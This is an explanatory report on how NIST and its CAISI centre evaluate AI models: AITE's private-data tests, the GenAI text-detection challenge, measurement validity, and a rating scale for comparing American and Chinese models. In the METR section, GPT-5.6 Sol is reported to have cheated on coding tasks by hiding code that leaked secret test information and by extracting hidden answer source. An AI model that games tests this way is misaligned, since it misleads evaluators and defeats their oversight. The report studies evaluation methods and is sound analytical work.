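Outsiders can join AITE as data providers or as model providers. A data provider brings a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and NIST measures leading models on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

NIST sets the task in FRTE, but AITE lets the data's owner propose one. A hospital, for example, could find out which model reads its scans best without publishing the scans. Because the owner knows the answers, its own model could not fairly take that test.

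In the FAQs for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is not secret but that agencies must restrict. But the road map from NIST (2026) lists security good enough for such information as an aim of the finished programme, so anyone with sensitive data would want to know which protections exist now.

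The road map has four phases but no dates. In the current first phase, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of new tests and models while it works out its procedures. The second phase adds variety, the third adds large numbers of tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth. Models wait in a single first-come, first-served queue. A public leaderboard lists each model's name, the dataset, the task, the score and its uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* also promises a summary report at least once a year.

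### Quantum dots

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons. Engineers tune one by changing voltages and plotting its electrical response as a charge stability diagram. The test described in NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) has 641 trials. In each, the model sees a small patch of a diagram and gives probabilities for no dot, a single dot and a double dot.

The answer key also consists of probabilities. An algorithm traces the measured image as a wireframe, and a geometric method based on known physics works out how likely each state is. Four experts independently checked the labelled diagrams by eye. The score is the mean squared error:

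error on one image = sum of (model's probability − correct probability)² over the three states ÷ 3

Suppose the correct answer is certainly a single dot, and the model gives 10% to no dot, 70% to a single dot and 20% to a double dot. Its error is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or about 0.047. A model that gave 100% to a wrong state would have an error of 0.667. NIST averages the errors over all 641 images.

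### Genome variants

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Software that reads DNA sometimes reports variants that are not there or gets their details wrong, and experts check its reports by looking at images of the sequencing data. Each of 10,000 trials in NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) gives the model such an image with a list of reported variants, and the model must judge whether they are all correct.

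A miss means that the model accepted a list containing a mistake. A false alarm means that it rejected a correct list.

average error rate = (miss rate + false alarm rate) ÷ 2

A model that accepted every list would have a miss rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero, for a score of 0.5. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome because most stretches contain no variants. The score therefore measures performance on hard cases, and a laboratory could not use it to predict the error rate over a whole genome.

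### Public safety events

In the third test, the model sees three frames from a video and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. There are 3,000 trials. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) combines the two kinds of error in a detection cost function:

cost = C<sub>miss</sub> × P<sub>event</sub> × miss rate + C<sub>false alarm</sub> × (1 − P<sub>event</sub>) × false alarm rate

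C<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of a miss, which NIST sets at 1, and C<sub>false alarm</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, which it sets at 20. P<sub>event</sub> is the assumed chance that an event is taking place, 1%. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every event, at a cost of 0.01. NIST divides by that figure, which gives:

normalised cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A perfect system scores 0, and one that never raises an alarm scores 1.

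The weights are surprising because they make missing an emergency one-twentieth as bad as sending a dispatcher to look at harmless pictures. P<sub>event</sub> already accounts for the many false alarms that rare events produce, so rarity doesn't explain the weights. The formula seems to come from an older test, since the specification still mentions matching a "target individual".

The videos are scripted, which gives NIST a reliable answer key but makes the test easier in one respect. The three frames come from the start, middle and end of any event, so the model does not have to find the event in hours of footage. NIST's *TRECVid 2008 Evaluation for Event Detection* (2008) used airport surveillance video instead.

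### The first results

AITE started with results from one model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1" and describes only as open source and released in autumn 2025. The test data are from April 2026, so the model could not have trained on them. Its scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and lower is better in all three tests. The last column is calculated from NIST's formulas.

| Test | Trials | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score available without looking at the images |
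|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.222 or better, by giving each state one-third |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1, by never raising an alarm |

The model did worse than blind guessing on the first two tests. On the quantum dot test, it must often have been confidently wrong. A model that always claimed certainty would score 0.27 if it picked the wrong state about 40% of the time. On the genome test, the whole interval lies above 0.5, and reversing every answer would have improved the score to about 0.44. The model was therefore responding to something in the trials, but in the wrong direction. It is unclear from the scores whether the images, the prompt or something else misled it, and a developer who cannot see the trials would have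 trouble finding out.

The public safety score is hard to reconcile with the published formula. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 1,980 ÷ 3,000, or 0.66, to the cost. A score of 0.0688 therefore means either that the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, or that NIST used different weights. NIST dates the submission 1 May, four weeks before the date on the specification. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm were swapped, the false-alarm rate would be multiplied by about 5, and a model with 2% misses and 1% false alarms would score 0.07. The results page lists only the combined score, not the separate miss and false-alarm rates.

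If the model really raised no false alarms, the interval is much too narrow. NIST calculates it by bootstrapping, or rescoring random resamples of the same trials, and no resample can contain an error that never occurred. Even 3,000 trials without a false alarm would leave a true rate of one in 1,000 possible. That rate would add 1.98 to the cost and make the model score worse than a system that never raised an alarm. With the published weights, the test needs many more trials.

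In mid-August the leaderboard still listed only Example Model 1, and NIST does not appear to have announced another entrant since. By contrast, FRTE's 4 September update added software from 15 developers, seven of them new, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. AITE is a few months old and still limits entries, so it is too early to call the nearly empty leaderboard a failure.

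NIST will accept any model that fits its interface, but its FAQs do not make clear whether developers could connect closed models through their own servers. Doing so would send the test images outside the sealed environment.

### Writers, prompters and detectors

In the GenAI Text Challenge, systems that generate text compete against detectors, which NIST calls discriminators. The detectors judge whether a person or a machine wrote each text.

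In a pilot that NIST began in April 2024, generators summarised collections of articles and detectors judged whether a person or a machine had written each summary. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some generators could deceive most detectors, while some detectors could catch almost all the generators. In some pairings, the detector rated the machine's summaries as almost certainly written by a person. Six generator teams made 48 valid submissions and 11 detector teams made 348, according to NIST slides (2025).

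Iyer and colleagues also report that detectors improved over the rounds. But the number of detector teams fell from 11 to 8 and then 6, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out. The pilot left out text that people write with some help from AI, which is probably the harder case for a school or publisher.

NIST's (2026) plan adds a third role, the prompter. Prompters write one set of instructions for the generators to produce accurate text and another to produce misleading text that the public would believe. According to NIST's *GenAI* page, the misleading text can help train detectors. Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe each passage, and NIST plans to check those predictions against human judgments.

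NIST scores detection with two measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the detector's score and the truth, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, so lower is better. A detector that gave every machine text 0.02 and every human text 0.01 would have a perfect AUC because it ranks every machine text above every human one. But its Brier score on the machine texts would be 0.96, and a reader would conclude from its scores that people had written everything.

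NIST has not settled what counts as success for a text generator. Under the February plan, the best AUC is close to 0.5, because text that looks more human than human writing is "an artifact of over-deception". By June, the challenge page listed any AUC of 0.5 or below as a success. A generator that drove a detector's AUC down to 0.1 would therefore fail under the February plan but succeed under the June rule. Under either rule, a generator's score depends on which detectors enter, so scores from different years would not be comparable.

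### Containers and closed models

In the pilot, generator teams sent NIST their finished summaries. In 2026, generator and detector teams must submit a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run, including the model's weights. NIST runs it on its own servers against blind data, with the network switched off. The program can only read from one input folder and write to one output folder, and NIST disqualifies teams that try to get around the isolation. The program must also give the same output for the same input wherever possible.

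NIST makes an exception for systems built on closed models. It will publish a list of approved services, and its examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A submitted program can contact only those services, using an access key that NIST supplies when the program runs. This is a sensible compromise, but it has the usual weakness of testing through an API, and the remote model's output may not meet the rule on repeatability.

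Teams cannot enter an unmodified closed model. They have to add something substantial, such as a search step or a procedure for checking drafts. NIST runs the unmodified models itself for comparison, as it did in the pilot with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An entry's score therefore reflects both the model and what the team built around it.

NIST also admits only models of American origin and bars modified versions of foreign ones. This excludes systems built on Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, so the challenge may provide little evidence of how well detectors catch text from those systems.

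The final phase was originally due to close on 30 October 2026. By June NIST had moved the dry run to September and October and left both test phases without dates. In late October NIST still described the dry-run submissions as coming soon, so the pilot's results are the only published results for text.

### Breadth by adding tests

AITE keeps the old method by returning to small tasks. Its three tests use models that can write essays, but the models only have to give three probabilities or a yes-or-no decision. The prompt in the quantum dot test never changes, so a small image classifier that ignored the text could enter and might well win. That would be useful to a physicist who wants a tool for tuning quantum dots, but it would not be evidence of general ability.

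NIST plans to broaden the programme by adding tests, with "on the order of hundreds" when it is finished. This would give buyers a much better chance of finding a test that resembles their own problem. Each new test still needs somebody to supply unseen data and establish the right answers. The quantum dot test lists four "task champions".

The choice of tests would also affect what the collection measured. In the early phases, NIST will select data providers partly by how easily it can integrate their tests. Tasks with clear answer keys are easier to integrate than advice, negotiation or long pieces of writing, so even hundreds of tests could leave out much of what people use general-purpose models for. NIST warns against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. Even with many more tests, it expects only that "some generalization of results might be possible in some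 circumstances".

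## Saying what a general-purpose model is being measured for

Each of AITE's first three tests measures something narrow, such as a model's average error in judging how many quantum dots a diagram shows. Officials and buyers usually want to know something broader, such as how capable a model is. They cannot learn that from more test questions until somebody decides what "capable" means.

### Measurands

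The International Vocabulary of Metrology, a dictionary of measurement terms maintained jointly by the main international standards bodies, defines a measurand as the quantity someone intends to measure. One of its examples is the length of a steel rod at 20°C. Steel expands by about 11.5 millionths of its length per degree, so a one-metre rod in a room at 23°C is about 35 micrometres longer than it would be at 20°C, and the laboratory has to correct for the difference.

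Suppose the specification asked only for the length "at room temperature". One laboratory might measure the rod at 18°C and another at 24°C, and their results would differ by 69 micrometres even with perfect instruments. The vocabulary's term for this is definitional uncertainty. It comes from the limited detail in the definition of a measurand, so only a fuller definition can reduce it.

There is little uncertainty about how a false non-match rate is defined. NIST has to specify the program, the set of pairs of photographs showing the same person, the false match rate used to set the threshold, and how to count photographs in which the program finds no face. Two laboratories with the same photographs and rules would count the same misses. Changing the photographs can change the rate a great deal, but a tester can say which ones were used.

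The word "capability" doesn't specify how many attempts a model gets or how many must succeed. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a test, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per problem, it solves 60% of the problems on average. With three attempts, it solves 94% if only one answer must be correct (1 − 0.4³), but 22% if all three must be (0.6³). The 94% figure is most relevant to an attacker who can check whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't, while the 22% figure is more relevant to a hospital that needs the same right answer every time.

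The tester also has to choose the problems, the language, the harness, the spending limit and whether to measure the model's best or typical performance. Running the test a thousand more times would make each percentage more precise but would not show which one measures the model's ability.

### Broad benchmarks and what they stand for

Because capability is a construct, testers also have to show construct validity, meaning that their questions measure capability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the example of an intelligence benchmark. If its construct validity is high, a model that does well is in some sense intelligent, but with low validity the score may be irrelevant or misleading.

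The best-known criticism of broad benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). It objected that AI researchers were using a few influential benchmarks as stand-ins for general ability, though the benchmarks lacked the construct validity needed to measure it, and were treating each record score as progress towards flexible AI.

Part of the difficulty is that the mix of questions in a test can determine which model scores higher, and the term "general ability" does not specify the right mix. Suppose model A gets 90% of law questions and 60% of mathematics questions right, while model B gets 70% and 80%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. If two-thirds of the questions are about law, A wins by 80% to 73%. If two-thirds are about mathematics, B wins by 77% to 70%.

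NIST came to a similar view from its own experience. Its *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, counted hundreds of past evaluations covering thousands of AI systems. NIST staff nevertheless did not believe that anyone could develop a single meaningful way to measure all of AI, and they proposed to concentrate on the applications where the need was greatest. They also divided trustworthiness into parts such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. How much each part matters depends on where an organisation uses the system, so a single trustworthiness score would be right for only some users.

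*Measuring what Matters* examined 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for how researchers try to establish construct validity. It warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can misdirect research and mislead policymakers. It proposes better reporting and a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The scale of the review shows that the question now extends far beyond the few famous tests that Raji and colleagues had in mind.

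Psychologists have long used two checks on whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check is harder to pass with language models, because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If two reasoning tests correlate at 0.9 with each other but also at 0.9 with a trivia quiz, they may be measuring little more than how large and well trained each model is.

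### One set of questions, or all the questions like them

Even with satisfactory questions, a tester can measure two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduced the report NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes them. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean.

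Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives exactly the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no error from one run to the next. But another 100 questions of the same kind might have suited it better or worse. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the standard deviation of those scores is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.458. The standard error for the population is therefore:

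standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of questions) = 0.458 ÷ 10 = 0.046

The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%. To narrow it, the tester needs more questions, because repeating the same ones adds no new information.

Most models are less consistent. The scores vary partly because questions differ in how hard they are for the model, and partly because the model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The squares of the standard errors are:

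benchmark accuracy: variation within questions ÷ (questions × runs)

generalized accuracy: (variation between questions + variation within questions ÷ runs) ÷ questions

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models that all average 70% on 100 questions.

| Model's behaviour | Standard error for the fixed set, 1 run | Fixed set, 10 runs | Population, 1 run | Population, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
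| Always right on 70 questions, always wrong on 30 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Always right on 50, always wrong on 10, right half the time on 40 | 3.2 points | 1.0 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| A 70% chance on every question | 4.6 points | 1.4 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |

The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, gives 4.6 points in every row. This is correct for the population after one run but too large for the fixed set in the first two rows, which is why NIST describes this method as under-confident about benchmark accuracy.

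The choice can decide whether one model beats another. A second model might get 74 questions right, also consistently, solving 14 that the first model missed and missing 10 that the first one solved. It is then certainly four points better on this set of questions. Across the population of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to which questions were picked. NIST found the same with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

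A buyer choosing between models almost always wants to know how well they perform on questions outside the benchmark, because those are the questions the buyer will use the model for. Performance on the benchmark itself is still useful to a developer checking whether a software change improved results on a fixed test.

### Estimating both with a mixed model

NIST proposes a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that other fields already use widely. It estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. In a simple version:

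log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method is "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed number and the questions' difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. It estimates the spread of the difficulties from the answers.

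The evaluator estimates benchmark accuracy by averaging the model's chances of answering correctly over the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy by averaging them over the whole bell curve of question difficulty. If the curve centres on 0 and has a standard deviation of 2, the model with an ability of 1 would answer about 65% of the question population correctly, because hard questions lower its average more than easy ones raise it.

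The evaluator needs repeated runs, several AI models, or both. If one model answers each question only once, the evaluator can't tell whether it missed a question because the question was hard or because it was unlucky. NIST used 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but its intervals were narrower. The narrowing depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, and evaluators can check some of these against the data.

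The estimates also provide information that a percentage score doesn't. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

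Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, gave another example. The models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their success varied more from question to question. The reverse was true on the logic problems. Running the test again would therefore help more with the logic problems, while an evaluator who wants a better estimate for the table problems should write new questions.

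CAISI uses a closely related method, item response theory, to place rival models on one scale, but the statistics do not show what that scale measures. An interval for generalized accuracy depends on the questions resembling a random sample of some population, and test writers seldom have a list of possible questions to sample from. They write what they can, or deliberately select hard cases, as NIST did when it chose difficult regions of the genome. The 4.6 points account for chance variation among similar questions, but not for the possibly much larger risk that a buyer's own work is unlike any of them.

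### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI agents, showed how much a scoring rule can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person, and the model may work much faster or slower. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a time horizon of about two hours.

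Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret marking tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the result in three ways.

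| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its answers were the same. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

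To see where the differences come from, suppose the model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on eight, and solves one of the other two. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them can skew the result, because it leaves only two tasks and the model may have chosen to cheat on the hardest ones. After discarding cheating attempts, METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

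The three rules measure different things. The standard rule measures how long a task the model will complete as instructed, which suits an employer deciding what work to hand over. It may underestimate what the model could do without cheating, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it legitimately. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the marking program by any means. This is evidence of skill at finding flaws in software, but poor evidence that the model could finish a month-long project. The wording of the instructions is also part of the definition, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

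CAISI ran into a milder version of this problem when agents crashed a server instead of exploiting its flaw. NIST's face recognition evaluation, FRTE, largely avoids it because NIST decides in advance how to count failures and a face matcher cannot access the answer key.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable as a rough estimate of the model's level, though outsiders have to rely on OpenAI, which sells the model, for some of the evidence.

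### Guidance for evaluators

NIST and its foreign partners have responded to these criticisms mostly with advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, at the end of January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft is for technical staff who run tests that a computer can mark. It begins with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running the tests and analysing and reporting the results.

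This sequence partly answers the complaint, because testers must state a purpose before choosing questions. NIST also concedes that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose, and recommends them mainly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes whose ten members include the European Union, Britain, Japan and the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct (what they want to measure), and then consider whether the test measures it. They should give an operational definition, list what they have left out, and measure each component separately. For "graduate-level science", for example, an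 evaluator might say that the test covers written questions in physics, chemistry and biology but no laboratory work, and report the three subjects separately.

The network also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to measure. It advises checking automatic marks against human judgments on a representative sample. For comparisons between models, it recommends always marking answers the same way but allowing prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a badly chosen prompt would otherwise lower a model's score.

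The network's agreement with NIST is weaker confirmation than it looks because CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss these practices, and NIST said the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft. The guide also omits several of the hardest matters. It refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, where METR ran into trouble, and it doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all its advice and still claim too much for a score.

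Compliance is voluntary, too. The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the network, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result has the cause the tester thinks it has), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

NIST's other drafts move away from a single score. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced one of them on 7 August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to build an assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks". The blocks relate to whatever concepts the organisation wants to measure. According to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation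 Framework* (2026), this lets organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

A hospital buying software to summarise patients' notes might measure missed allergies and the time doctors save, using data from a trial on its own wards. Those are much clearer targets than "medical reasoning". But another hospital might choose different measures, and then nobody could compare the two results. FRTE and TREC were valuable largely because everybody took the same test. The TEVV-Athlon gives up that comparability in return for relevance, which suits a buyer but not a government that wants to rank models or follow progress.

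The newest draft concerns a quantity that is easier to define. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments, until 22 February, on guidance for measuring uplift. A study of uplift asks how much better people do a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

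If 30 of 100 volunteers complete a task with the model and 20 of another 100 complete it without the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The result still depends on the volunteers, the task and the time allowed, but the researchers can state all three. Unlike an automated benchmark, the comparison includes people. Its disadvantages are the cost of recruiting them and the size of the error, which in this example is large enough that the true uplift could be zero.

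### Scores that only need to predict

Someone could accept all the criticism of broad benchmarks and still use them to predict how well a model will do a particular job. Suppose a company records the overall benchmark scores of 20 models and the share of its customers' questions that each one resolves. If the models with higher scores consistently resolved more, and the pattern held for the next five models, the company could reasonably use the score to choose another, even if nobody could say what the score measured. The network accepts this use. It tells evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome that matters.

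This is the best defence of an aggregate score, and METR reasoned the same way when it fell back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Defining precisely what is measured does not guarantee useful predictions either. For example, a face matcher's very low false non-match rate on mugshots does not predict how often it will fail on images from an airport gate's camera.

The defence requires somebody to check the predictions. The company had to define "resolved" and count cases, so it needed a measurand for the outcome, even if it didn't need one for the score. A relationship between scores and outcomes in past models may also not hold for new ones, especially if contamination has raised their scores. And a score that separates weak models from strong ones may not help buyers choose among the top three, which is the decision most of them face.

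A company can count resolved questions every week, but governments have no long record of the outcomes that worry them most, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, to check a benchmark against. For these risks, officials have to define the dangerous task and measure how well a model, or a person using it, can perform it.

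## How the US government scores rival models on one scale

CAISI, a centre within NIST, gives each model it assesses one score for overall capability and uses the scores to estimate how far Chinese developers trail American ones. In 2021 NIST staff had doubted that anyone could find a single meaningful way to measure all of AI. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July and released on 17 July, placed that model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out in December 2025.

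CAISI had assessed Chinese models before. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and in November it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that an earlier test of DeepSeek-R1 took less than a week but was not published.

### Running the models

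DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights, so CAISI could download both models and run them on its own cloud servers. No question passed through a Chinese company's computers, and neither developer could change its model during the test. CAISI reached the American models through cloud-based APIs, which required sending its private questions to outside servers. Nobody has shown that any leaked, but the questions were better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones, so a leak would be more likely to raise American scores.

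An evaluator who hosts a model can also set it up badly. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced a result on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. It ran that model compressed to 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its users. These checks would catch a serious fault, but they are weaker evidence that the setup suited long agent tasks, since GPQA is a multiple-choice exam.

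In the main agent tests, every model worked inside the same simple harness from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. CAISI limited each run by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but rereads them so often that its total input is 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000 tokens. That is within the 1 million limit for CAISI's hacking and code-translation tests, but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified.

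For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer safety filters. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

### Nine tests, three of them decisive

The DeepSeek evaluation used nine current tests in five domains. The percentages come from CAISI.

| Test | Domain | Maker and status | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
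|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | CAISI, public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | CAISI, private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | ARC Prize, hidden | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | OpenAI, public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | OpenAI, public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | New York University, public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
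| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI, public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | CAISI, public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI, public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. In each one, the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the new version. CAISI built the mathematics tests from existing student competitions.

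DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 88% on the last six tests in the table, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for GPT-5.5. On the first three, it averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek had claimed that its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The six public tests support that claim, at least for Opus 4.6, and CAISI's much lower estimate depends on the other three.

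For GLM-5.2, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 again came close to GPT-5.5 on the same six public tests, averaging 89% against 92%, but fell well behind on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, averaging 34% against 63%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated.

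The GLM-5.2 report evaluates safeguards separately from the capability scale. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship.

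### From answers to a score

An average of percentages depends on how hard the tests happen to be. CAISI instead uses a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The core is the log-odds formula that also appears in NIST's mixed model. CAISI converts the results into points, similar to chess ratings:

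chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability) ÷ 400</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and each extra 200 by about three.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are 10<sup>460 ÷ 400</sup>, or about 14, times as good. On a task of difficulty 1,000:

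GPT-5.5: odds of 10<sup>260 ÷ 400</sup> = 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82%

DeepSeek V4 Pro: odds of 10<sup>−200 ÷ 400</sup> = 0.32 to 1, a chance of 24%

On an easy task of difficulty 400, the chances would be 99% and 91%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 58 percentage points on the harder task but only 8 on this one. Tests that nearly every leading model passes are therefore of little use for determining which model is stronger.

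Odds calculated from the table do not give a ratio of 14; on CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times DeepSeek's. This is partly because a test mixes easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks had a difficulty of 400 and half had a difficulty of 1,600, GPT-5.5 would solve 56% overall and DeepSeek 46%. The ratio of their overall odds would then be only 1.5, even though it is 14 on each task.

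CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones that are mostly too easy for today's best models. Not every model has to take every test, because the other models' answers help establish how difficult each task is. CAISI can therefore compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even though the tests have changed. It can also estimate scores on partly completed benchmarks, such as DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it attempted only some of the puzzles.

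The formula assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, but PortBench and ExploitBench give partial credit. Neither report explains how partial marks enter the calculation. CAISI has promised a fuller account of its method.

### From a score to "eight months behind"

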